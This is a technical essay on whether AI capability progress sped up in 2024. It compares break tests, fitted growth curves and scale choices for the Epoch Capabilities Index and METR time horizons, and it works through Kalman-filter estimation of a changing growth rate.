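| o1-preview, September 2024 | 10 | 136 days |
| o1, December 2024 | 8 | 143 days |

As the line's start date moves later, the doubling time gets shorter until mid-2024, then settles at around 140 days. A single break in 2024 would produce this pattern. If the pace had kept rising, each later start should have given a shorter doubling time, although eight to eleven models are too few to rule out a modest further rise. METR's figure of 89 days comes from its newer set of tasks, so the size of the speed-up also depends on the version of the test.

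Choosing the start date after looking at the chart is also a search for a break, so it needs the same correction. Epoch AI ran a formal search on METR's series and estimated that the pace increased by 40% in October 2024. The corresponding estimates for the ECI are an 85% increase and April 2024. The two results don't independently confirm each other, because the series cover many of the same models and both include a lot of programming.

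### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

A test of one line against two can't show that two lines are the right shape, because a smooth curve may fit just as well. Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of eight curves addresses this. Besides the ECI and METR's horizon, it covers an index built from single questions in several mathematics benchmarks and another built from WeirdML V2, the newer version of the machine-learning test. The eight curves, in order of how fast they eventually grow, were:

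| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | stays constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | differs between the two kinds of model |
| Line with at most one break | BIC decides whether to include the break | changes once or not at all |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
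| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

The result could depend on which models are included in the fit, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. The first kept only models that set a record. The second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third used the best score to date for each day, which stays flat between records. The fourth replaced those flat stretches with straight lines from one record to the next. The third and fourth use daily values so that a burst of releases doesn't count more than a quiet period.

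Epoch AI ranked the curves by how well they forecast later scores from earlier ones. It had decided beforehand to rely mainly on average error over the next six months. To test the ranking, it left out one model at a time, or a tenth of the days, and checked whether a different curve ranked first.

On the three measures where the reasoning split forecast best, reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and improved roughly two to three times as fast. The main conclusions were the same for all four ways of preparing the data. But several accelerating curves forecast almost as well as the split, so the comparison is much stronger evidence against a single line than for any particular alternative. The comparison also covers a short period. There were no reasoning models before September 2024, so until then the split was the same as a single line, and it could forecast better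 only from about the end of 2024 onward.

The single line did best on WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests that this benchmark measures something developers have not been training for, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics problems, which developers can use in training because a computer can check the answers. If this explains the difference, AI progress may have sped up much less on tasks whose results are hard to check. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a real break could easily have gone unnoticed.

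### Did reasoning models cause the break?

In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the ECI rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. These rates come from separate lines fitted to 13 reasoning models and 10 others. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the other line. At the slower pace, that gap equals about nine months of progress.

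The best break date for two joined lines was April 2024, five months before any reasoning model came out. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because two joined lines can't show a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September, the steeper line would have to start earlier to reach the higher level in time. The line for reasoning models, extended backwards, meets the other line in February 2024, so a spring break and an autumn jump could be the same event.

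However, at least part of the speed-up began before reasoning models and also affected non-reasoning models. The frontier for non-reasoning models hardly moved between March 2023 and February 2024, going from 126.2 to 126.5, but rose at about 11 points a year from April 2024 to February 2025, nearly as fast as the frontier for reasoning models. The figure of 6 points a year is an average over these two periods. Epoch AI notes that several other changes came at around the same time, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its answers earn a reward. The ECI alone can't separate these causes.

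### Analyses that find no clear bend

A reanalysis of METR's data reached a more cautious conclusion than Epoch AI's comparison. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post, combines METR's two steps (estimating the horizons and fitting the trend) in one statistical model and allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It compares four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law and an S-shaped curve that levels off. All four fit the results about equally well.

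The main analysis uses only METR's newer data, which begin around the time of the suspected break. It therefore tests whether the pace has kept changing since then, and the data are insufficient to tell. When an appendix adds the older models, a bend becomes visible that a single smooth curve doesn't fit well. The author didn't fit a line with a break because each fit takes a long time to compute. The post is therefore compatible with a break in 2024, but it weakens any claim to know the shape of the curve after the break.

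ADeLe, a set of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, gives stronger reason to doubt that a break occurred. Each question has a difficulty rating on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, and each model gets an ability score on the same scales. Across 21 models, the frontier rose along nearly straight lines in almost all of the ten groups of abilities, with no visible break. One scale is close to the logarithm of the time a person would need to answer, so it resembles METR's horizon. Its trend was also straight.

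Still, the evidence from ADeLe is weaker than that from the ECI. The 21 models include none of Anthropic's, and they answered in text only, without tools. No question has a difficulty above 5, a level the best models have now passed, so the scores at the end of the series are the least reliable. The analysis used only straight-line fits, checked by eye. Like every test in this section, it also takes its scale as given, although a trend that is straight on one scale can bend on another.

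### What a past break means for forecasts

Progress sped up in 2024, so forecasts based on the whole record underestimate its pace. For the ECI, a forecaster should start from roughly 14 points a year, because models released before 2024 are a poor guide to the current pace.

But a break does not show that the new pace will last. The slope has changed once, so it can change again, and a test on past scores cannot predict when. If the cause was a new training method, the future pace depends on how much more that method can improve scores. These searches also cannot detect a change among the newest models. Jaffe and Sherburn's search needs at least three models after the break, and Epoch AI's leaves out the last tenth of the dates. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to study how many months this delays detection.

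Curves that agree about the past can also disagree widely about the future. The LessWrong reanalysis gives average dates for when METR's horizon would reach one month and 125 years of human work:

| Shape of the trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |

Depending on the shape of the curve, the projected dates differ by ten months for the nearer milestone and by more than two and a half years for the distant one. The S-shaped curve almost never reaches either milestone. All four curves fit about equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as how much computing power developers will be able to buy.

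Projections can depend heavily on the slope estimated after a break. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the pace since December 2025 into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might automate AI research, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast, because it assumes that a pace measured over less than a year, on eight tasks, will continue until late 2028.

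## Could the choice of scale create an apparent acceleration?

A break test assumes that equal distances on a scale represent equal amounts of progress. On the ECI, for example, a rise from 120 to 130 points must represent as much progress as a rise from 150 to 160. If the second rise represents less progress, steady progress will look like acceleration.

### The same models on three scales

Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months, each with twice the time horizon of the last. The last column below shows their scores on an invented test that gives five points for each doubling up to 16 minutes and ten for each doubling after that.

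| Model | Horizon in minutes | Doublings above one minute | Points on the invented test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | 32 | 5 | 30 |
| 5 | 64 | 6 | 40 |

The models rank in the same order in all three columns. But progress accelerates throughout when measured in minutes, is constant in doublings, and has a trend break at the third model on the test.

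In general, let x be a model's position on one scale and g(x) its position on another. If x′ is the pace on the first scale and x″ its acceleration, then

acceleration on the second scale = g″(x)(x′)² + g′(x)x″

Even when x″ is zero, the first term remains unless g is a straight line. Changing the zero point or unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, is a straight-line change and doesn't change the slope ratio. Epoch AI's choice of 130 and 150 points for its two reference models therefore can't have caused the bend in the ECI. The scale could have caused it only if its points are unevenly spaced.

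METR's data provide a real example. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, replaces the fixed 50% success rate with the success rate of METR's human testers. The resulting horizon rises much more steeply than METR's and gives stronger evidence of faster-than-exponential growth.

The spacing of points on the scale would have to be quite uneven to explain the 2024 bend entirely. The ECI's slope rose by about 85%, so a point above the level of spring 2024 (about 127) would have to represent only 54% as much improvement as a point below it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a 40% rise for METR's series, for which the corresponding figure is 71%.

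### Lewis's argument that both series share an artefact

In *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that neither series has a privileged scale. He accepts that both put models in roughly the right order but doesn't think the distances between models mean much.

In the ECI, the distances between models depend on the logistic curve that links capability to score. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, a model that scores 50% is one unit above a model that scores 27%, and a model that scores 88% is two units above the one that scores 50%. Another curve would give other distances, and we cannot tell from the data which curve is right. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at the floor and ceiling, and Lewis points out that it fit about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). The index also assumes that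 every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores give only the order of the models.

The time horizon is measured in a natural unit, minutes, but Lewis doubts that minutes are proportional to ability. By METR's corrected figures, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to minutes, the gain between these two versions would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in the horizon. He also finds that the horizon doubles with roughly every six percentage points a model gains in raw score on METR's tasks.

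Lewis then proposes one explanation for the 2024 bend in both series. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are especially good at these, so adding them could make the ECI favor those models and make general progress look faster. In the ECI's fit, benchmarks released since 2024 are about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. The ratio is about two without the setting that pulls the steepness estimates toward zero.

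METR's suite similarly joins 66 very short tasks to 162 longer ones. A long task requires many steps, and one mistake can ruin it. If each of 20 independent steps succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p²⁰. Raising p from 95% to 98% adds only 3 percentage points on a one-step task but lifts success on the 20-step task from 36% to 67%. A steadily improving model would therefore gain points slowly on the short tasks and quickly on the long ones. Lewis finds that the frontier's score began to rise faster once it reached about 25% of the suite, roughly where the short tasks run out.

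He calls this evidence far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may be steeper, in which case the ECI's formula corrects for the difference and the bend is real. Older benchmarks may also look less steep than they are, because most models in the data score near the maximum on them.

### Would the bend survive another curve?

A commenter on Lewis's post asked what evidence would count against the argument, and proposed refitting the ECI with other curves or scoring each model only on benchmarks that existed before it. Lewis replied that he expected the speed-up to still appear with other curves and to shrink only mildly with older benchmarks. Neither of them reported a refit, so this is a guess, though it carries some weight because Lewis is the critic.

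The bend would probably remain if a different curve were used for all benchmarks. Changing the curve stretches and squeezes each benchmark in the same way, and the ECI covers its range with dozens of overlapping benchmarks, so these distortions should largely average out over long distances. The curve's shape could create the bend only if it changed systematically between older and newer benchmarks.

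Lewis also notes that the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, and takes this to suggest that the choice of curve matters little for the broad picture. But the correlation is weak evidence about whether that choice affects the apparent acceleration, because even a line whose slope rises by 85% halfway along has a correlation of 0.99 with a straight line.

The tilt toward reasoning is a distortion only if reasoning does not matter more at higher levels of ability. Lewis concedes that it may matter more, in which case harder tests should contain more reasoning. Tests that favour reasoning models also can't easily explain why the frontier for models without reasoning training sped up in 2024. A scale with stretched spacing above a certain level could still explain it, because the stretching would affect every model that passed that level.

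### A nearly flat stretch in METR's scale

Nguyen and Fithian tested the spacing of the time horizon directly, using results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's human time makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which they allowed to take any shape as long as it never fell:

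log-odds of success = α − βf(log₂ t)

Here t is the human time, f(log₂ t) is how difficult tasks of that length are for AI, and α is a model's ability. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. All models share the curve f and the slope β, but each has its own α. METR had tried a separate spline for each model, but this did not improve predictions.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI models, although people need up to 15 times as long for some as for others. A more detailed version, which lets individual tasks be harder or easier than their length suggests, has the same flat stretch.

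A small gain in ability lengthens a model's horizon a great deal where difficulty hardly rises with task length. Suppose that each doubling of task length adds a fifth of a unit of difficulty between 3 and 30 minutes, and one unit above 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes then takes about 0.7 units of ability, but extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes 3.3.

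To check the curve, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on task families that they had left out of the fit. On all 12 measures of accuracy, both of their versions did better than METR's formula with one shared slope. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual models, the difference was within the margin of error.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They don't connect the flat stretch to the 2024 bend, but the frontier crossed that stretch at about the same time. The table combines METR's figures with older ones from *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's original results.

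| Model | Release | Horizon on original tasks | Horizon on newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | not re-estimated |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes | 5 to 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.7 minutes | not available |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | not available |
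| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |

The frontier entered the flat stretch with GPT-4 and left it between September 2024 and February 2025. It crossed most of the stretch in the nine months after GPT-4o's release. One could infer that horizons rose quickly in 2024 because that part of the scale was easy to cross.

The inference explains little of the bend. The frontier was already in the flat stretch from March 2023 to May 2024, when horizons barely rose. The speed-up also appears when that stretch is left out. Horizons grew by about 1.3 doublings a year below it, between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3.5 in 2022, and by about three a year above it, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison depends on a few noisy scores and two versions of the tasks, but the difference is large.

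Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores support the same conclusion. These scores depend on a model's results on all the tasks, so a local flat stretch barely affects them. After a change of zero point and unit, they match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons do. METR's series therefore works well as a scale of ability, even if its time labels are wrong between 2 and 30 minutes. With evenly spaced data, a match this close could hide a bend of about 30% at the midpoint, less than the 40% rise Epoch AI found.

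### Does an S-shaped curve fit better?

The choice of scale can also make progress appear to slow down. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. They concluded that a plateau was at least as plausible as continued exponential growth.

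Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, which had a large effect on the result. If a curve misses a 160-minute horizon by 20 minutes, the squared error is 400. If it gives GPT-4 a horizon of 10 minutes instead of 5, the squared error is only 25, although the estimate is twice the true value. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had fitted its line to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They also tested both curves on the scores used to fit them, and the S-curve has an extra parameter.

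Later models provide a better test. This kind of S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, here June 2025. The frontier models released just before and after that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on the original tasks, so the curve should level off at roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, five days after the newest model in the analysis, scored 289 minutes on those tasks, but its interval was wide enough to include 200.

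Opus 4.6 is harder to reconcile with the curve, because even the lower end of its interval is 5.3 hours. METR's newer tasks gave longer horizons for recent models, by 55% for GPT-5, but raising the curve's ceiling by 55% would bring it only to about five hours. Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, is further above the ceiling. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses the forecast as an example of the common mistake of assuming that growth will level off just when someone analyses it. He gives similar examples from official forecasts of solar power and birth rates.

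Ge and colleagues also fitted a second version, which multiplies one S-curve for basic abilities by another for reasoning. It puts the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026, and its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, so high scores from early 2026 aren't evidence against this version. Those scores don't rule out a later slowdown either, because *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that a curve that eventually levels off fit METR's newer results about as well as a straight line. But that curve levels off in estimated ability, not in minutes, and it may not have done so yet. The conference version of Ge and colleagues' paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), still says that the inflection point has passed. The models released since the first version are strong evidence against that claim.

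### Findings that depend less on the scale

Forecasts help because the date when a model overtakes its predecessors is the same on every scale that ranks the models in the same order. Extending the ECI's faster pace from Gemini 3 Pro gives a date for Claude Fable 5's score that is off by less than three weeks, while extending the old pace gives one that is off by seven months. The faster pace is clearly better for predicting ECI scores, whether the models or the benchmarks caused the change in pace.

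Agreement between measures is useful to the extent that they don't share a distortion. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times of two to six months in science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and similar rates in computer use, where horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain studied. However, all these horizons are measured in human time, so they could share a distortion from how human time relates to difficulty.

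The choice of success curve matters less. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of AI models on a public collection of mathematical programming problems, compared METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves gave closely matching rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. This agreement is reassuring about the broad trend, but detecting a change of slope requires more precision. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other curves reduced horizons by up to 35%, or 0.6 doublings. At 2.8 doublings a year, an error of that size in the newest estimate alone could change measured annual growth by about a fifth.

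An outside quantity such as human time gives the scale a meaning, but equal steps in that quantity may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian therefore recommend plotting difficulty against human time whenever a suite gains longer tasks, since the curve may flatten or steepen at those lengths too. Lewis prefers economic indicators because people care about them directly, though he notes that they lag behind the technology and depend on many other things. An outside unit can also stop tracking ability. A model that succeeded on more than half of tasks at every length would have an infinite 50% horizon, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that time horizons could become infinite without a matching rise in other measures of intelligence.

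## How does a filter follow a growth rate that keeps changing?

A state-space model lets the level and slope of a series change at any time, whereas a break test assumes that the slope changed on one date and was constant before and after it. The model treats level and slope as hidden quantities that show up only through noisy scores. The Kalman filter re-estimates both whenever a new score arrives, so an analyst can estimate the current pace without choosing a break date. Rudolf Kalman developed the method in the late 1950s, and the Apollo program used an extended version to track its spacecraft, according to *AI-Aided Kalman Filters* (Shlezinger, Revach and colleagues, 2024). Tracking benchmark progress is much the same problem as tracking a spacecraft, where someone has noisy readings of its position and also wants to know its speed.

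### The local linear trend model

Suppose a model comes out Δ years after the previous one in the series. The local linear trend model describes the new score with three equations:

level = previous level + Δ × previous slope + u

slope = previous slope + w

score = level + e

The measurement noise e has variance R. The random step w lets the slope change, and its variance is qΔ, where q is the drift variance. Over t years, the slope typically changes by √(qt) points a year, so longer gaps allow larger changes. Because the slope can change during a gap, the level also changes by a small random amount u, which has variance qΔ³/3 and covariance qΔ²/2 with w. These terms let the model handle unevenly spaced releases. *SpecKCast* (Rajabi, Karaimer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same terms to predict an image generator's output across skipped computing steps.

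*Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate* (Buncic, 2020) describes a version in which the level also takes random steps of its own. Without those steps, the trend's slope can change but its level can't jump. *An Introduction to State Space Time Series Analysis* (Commandeur and Koopman, 2007) shows that if the drift variance is also zero, the trend is a straight line.

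We can estimate the measurement noise, R, from published intervals. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.3 Codex a 90% interval from 153.70 to 159.65, which implies a standard deviation of 1.8 points. A single standard deviation describes METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 poorly, because the interval extends 2.5 doublings above the estimate but only 1.2 below it. The filter also can't use a result reported as "at least 16 hours" as an exact score.

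The filter treats errors in the scores as independent and averaging zero. Neither is quite true of the ECI's frontier series. Its errors average above zero because an error that raises an AI model's score helps it set a record, and they are not fully independent because models share benchmarks. If the index version changed, the score equation would also need a term for the offset between versions.

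### One update, step by step

GPT-5.2 Pro set a record of 155.07 on 11 December 2025. Suppose that on that date the filter estimates the level at 155.07, with a standard deviation of 1, and the slope at 14 points a year, with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose also that the two errors are uncorrelated. The next model to set a record, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 156.22 and came out 56 days later, so Δ is 0.153 years.

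The filter first predicts. The slope stays at 14, and the level rises by 14 × 0.153 = 2.1 points to 157.2. The uncertainty grows too. Let A be the variance of the level, B the variance of the slope and C their covariance. Just before the new score arrives, they are

A′ = A + 2ΔC + Δ²B + qΔ³/3

C′ = C + ΔB + qΔ²/2

B′ = B + qΔ

With a drift variance of 4, A′ is 1.22, C′ is 1.43 and B′ is 9.61. The errors in level and slope are now correlated, because if the slope is really above 14, the level has also risen further than predicted. A score measures only the level, so without this correlation the filter could not use it to correct the slope estimate.

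Next, the filter subtracts the forecast from the actual score. The difference, called the innovation, is 156.22 − 157.2 = −1.0. Its expected variance is V = A′ + R = 1.22 + 3.24 = 4.46, which gives a standard deviation of 2.1, so a miss of one point is unremarkable.

The filter then multiplies the surprise by A′/V = 0.27 to correct the level and by C′/V = 0.32 to correct the slope. These weights are called the Kalman gain. If a slower pace explained the whole one-point shortfall, the slope would have to be 6.5 points a year lower. The filter lowers it by only 0.3 points a year, about 5% of that, because measurement noise is a much more likely explanation.

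Finally, the filter updates its estimates and their uncertainty:

A = A′ − A′²/V

C = C′ − A′C′/V

B = B′ − C′²/V

The new level is 156.9 and the new slope is 13.7. The slope's standard deviation is still about 3, because the score removed slightly less uncertainty than 56 days of drift had added. The filter starts from these results at the next release, so it never has to reprocess the older scores.

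| | Drift variance 4 | Drift variance 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast score | 157.2 | 157.2 |
| Expected variance of the surprise | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Weight for the level | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Weight for the slope | 0.32 | 1.23 |
| New level | 156.9 | 156.9 |
| New slope, points a year | 13.7 | 12.8 |
| Standard deviation of the slope | 3.0 | 7.9 |

With a drift variance of 4, the slope typically changes by 2 points a year over the course of a year, so a pace of 14 might become 12 or 16. With a drift variance of 400, it typically changes by 20, so a pace of 14 could easily become 34 or turn negative. Such large changes are hard to believe for the ECI, whose pace rose by only about 7 points a year from 2021 to 2025. But a single score after a 56-day gap contains so little information about the slope that raising the drift variance from 4 to 400 changes the new slope by less than one point a year.

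### Following the series into June 2026

The settings matter more after several surprises have accumulated. The table continues the calculation through the next three record-setting models, with R taken from each model's published interval.

| Slope after each release, points a year | Drift variance 4 | Drift variance 400 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 13.7 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 14.0 | 14.3 |
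| GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | 14.8 | 18.3 |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 14.9 | 16.3 |

After GPT-5.5 Pro, two analysts using the same scores and the same method could report different paces, one barely above the usual 14 points a year and the other 30% above it. The second analyst should also report a standard deviation of about 9, which makes the apparent acceleration much less impressive.

The drift variance q sets how quickly old scores lose their influence on the estimated slope. If releases are frequent, the time this takes is proportional to the fourth root of R/q, where R is the noise variance, so a hundredfold rise in q shortens it by a factor of about three. With eight releases a year and a noise standard deviation of 1.8, the influence fades over roughly ten months when q is 4 and three months when q is 400. More scores don't reduce the uncertainty to zero, because the slope keeps changing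 as they arrive. In this example, the slope's standard deviation eventually settles at about 1.7 points a year when q is 4 and about 9 when q is 400.

All the slopes in the table are filtered estimates. To get smoothed estimates, the analyst runs the filter to the end of the data and then works backward, correcting each estimate using the one after it. Shlezinger and colleagues describe the usual procedure, the Rauch-Tung-Striebel smoother. With a drift variance of 400, Claude Fable 5's score lowers the estimated slope for 23 April from 18.3 to 16.6. With a drift variance of 4, it changes that estimate by less than 0.1.

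According to Shlezinger and colleagues, the Kalman filter has the lowest possible average squared error when the equations are linear, the noise is normal and the variances are correct. They add that it performs considerably worse when the assumed model differs from the real system. For AI benchmarks, the drift variance is the least certain part of the model.

### Why the estimated drift variance is so often zero

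The usual way to estimate q is maximum likelihood. The analyst runs the filter with many values of q and keeps the one that makes the observed surprises most probable. For surprises v with expected variances V, the logarithm of the likelihood is, apart from a constant,

−½ Σ(ln V + v²/V)

A larger q raises every V. This makes large surprises less improbable, but it also costs something through the term ln V, so q should be only as large as the surprises require. For the four releases of 2026, the likelihood barely distinguishes between very different settings:

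| Drift variance | Typical change of slope in a year | Slope on 9 June 2026 | Standard deviation | Likelihood relative to zero drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.8 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 14.9 | 2.6 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 15.3 | 4.2 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 20 | 16.3 | 9.0 | 0.53 |

The best of these settings for q is zero, which would mean that the slope never changes. But the likelihood at the extreme setting of 400 is still about half as high, so four scores provide almost no evidence against drift. Zero does best because the scores came unusually close to their forecasts. With q at zero, the four values of v²/V should add up to about four, but they add up to 0.9, and raising q only makes the expected surprises larger. If Epoch AI's intervals overstate the noise that matters here, R is too high, which also lowers the estimate of q.

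Estima's *Stock Watson JASA 1998* explains that the best fit to a quiet stretch of data may be a negative variance. A variance can't be negative, so the estimate stops at zero, and many different samples give that same estimate. Econometricians call this the pile-up problem.

Stock and Watson (1998), in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, measured how often this happens. They simulated series of 500 observations that scatter around a slowly drifting average. In one case, the standard deviation of each step of the drift was 1% of that of the noise. Over the full series, the average then moves by about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, which is small but roughly five times the standard error of a mean of 500 observations. Even so, when estimating the starting value as well, maximum likelihood put the drift at exactly zero in 65% of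 the simulated series. Treating the starting value as random with a very wide prior reduced that share to 35%.

An estimate of zero from 13 or 17 record-setting models is therefore weak evidence of a constant pace. It can also mislead, because a filter with q fixed at zero gives old scores as much weight as new ones, apart from differences in noise, and its reported uncertainty keeps shrinking even if the slope has changed.

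### Estimating a drift that may be small

Stock and Watson's remedy uses a break test, which searches over possible break dates for the highest F-statistic. This statistic tends to be larger when the average drifts more. They simulated it for many amounts of drift and recorded its median for each. An analyst calculates the statistic for the real series and looks up the drift whose median matches it. The resulting estimate is median-unbiased, meaning it is as likely to be too high as too low. A statistic below the median for zero drift still gives an estimate of zero. In the 1% case, this happened in 24% of simulated series.

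For growth in US output per person from 1947 to 1995, maximum likelihood gave a drift of zero or close to it, depending on how the starting value was treated. The median-unbiased estimates varied with the choice of break test, and the largest was 0.13. The table shows what different settings imply about the slowdown after 1970.

| Standard deviation of the quarterly step in trend growth | Source of the setting | Trend growth 1947–1970, % a year | Trend growth 1970–1995, % a year |
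|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maximum likelihood, starting value estimated | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.04 | Maximum likelihood, wide prior on starting value | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| 0.13 | Largest median-unbiased estimate | 2.16 | 1.47 |
| 0.62 | Upper end of its 90% interval | 2.43 | 1.23 |

The estimated slowdown ranges from zero to 1.2 percentage points a year, even though every row uses nearly 50 years of quarterly data. Someone who saw only the first row might conclude that the data showed a constant trend, but the estimation method imposed that result.

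Stock and Watson's published lookup table would not work for the ECI. Buncic stresses that the table is valid only for observations that scatter around a drifting average, or for models that can be rewritten in that form. Growth rates of economic output fit this description reasonably well. Measurement errors in benchmark scores behave differently, because a score that is too high makes growth look too fast before it and too slow after it. An analyst would have to simulate a new table using the actual release dates and noise levels, with many runs. TomDoan, in *Stock and Watson JASA 1998 (Median Unbiased Estimator)*, a post on a statistical software forum, says that the 5,000 simulations behind the original table left considerable error, and offers an expanded table.

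Median-unbiased estimation can also find drift where there is none. Buncic examined Holston, Laubach and Williams's model of the natural rate of interest, which uses this method to set how fast one hidden component drifts. An intermediate step used a slightly different model from the final one. Correcting this cut the estimated ratio of drift to noise from 0.030 to 0.0008. When Buncic simulated data in which the component did not drift, the uncorrected procedure gave a higher estimate than it had from the real data in up to 46% of cases.

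Buncic considers pile-up a problem only when the analyst must distinguish a very small variance from zero. For larger drifts, maximum likelihood with a wide prior on the starting value is more accurate and can do as well with as little as 65% of the data. *On a Standard Method for Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* (2021) adds that the estimated drift in US trend growth no longer piles up at zero in current data, though it may have done so in the data available in the early 2000s. *An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (2017) proposes a least-squares method and reports that its risk of pile-up is negligible.

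With series as short as the ECI's, an informative prior is probably more useful than a better estimator. The ECI's pace changed by about 7 points a year over the four years to late 2025. A random walk that typically moves that far in four years has a drift variance of 7²/4, or about 12. A prior centred there and spread over a factor of ten in each direction would cover anything from a nearly constant slope to one that changes by 11 points a year within a single year. This prior rests on one observed change, so a narrower one would be hard to defend.

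The prior will dominate the result for some time. If the four settings in the earlier table start with equal weight, the four scores from 2026 change the weights only to 29%, 29%, 26% and 16%. The combined estimate for June 2026 is 15.2 points a year, with a standard deviation of 4.6. Reporting the separate rows alongside this average lets readers see how much of the answer comes from the assumptions. Here the estimated slope varies only from 14.8 to 16.3, but its uncertainty nearly quadruples from the first row to the last.

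### How rolling regression and smoothing compare

A rolling regression fits a line to the latest few scores, or to those from the past year, and repeats the fit as new ones arrive. It needs no drift variance, but the window length serves the same purpose, since a short window adapts quickly but gives noisy estimates. Every score keeps its full weight until it drops out of the window, which can produce odd results.

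When GPT-5.3 Codex came out, a line through the latest five record-setting models had a slope of 14.0 points a year. A month later, GPT-5.4 Pro replaced GPT-5, released the previous August, in the five-model window, and the slope rose to 18.7. Adding GPT-5.4 Pro without dropping GPT-5 would have raised the slope only to 15.4, so more than two-thirds of the apparent acceleration came from dropping the old score. The filter's estimate rose by only 0.3 points a year with a drift variance of 4, and by 1.5 with a drift variance of 400.

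Fitting a curve instead of a line within the window makes the estimate at the end of the series even less reliable. *Real time estimation in local polynomial regression, with application to trend-cycle analysis* (2009) studied a cubic fit that statistical agencies have long used. At the final date, the estimated trend depended almost entirely on the latest observation, which made it extremely volatile.

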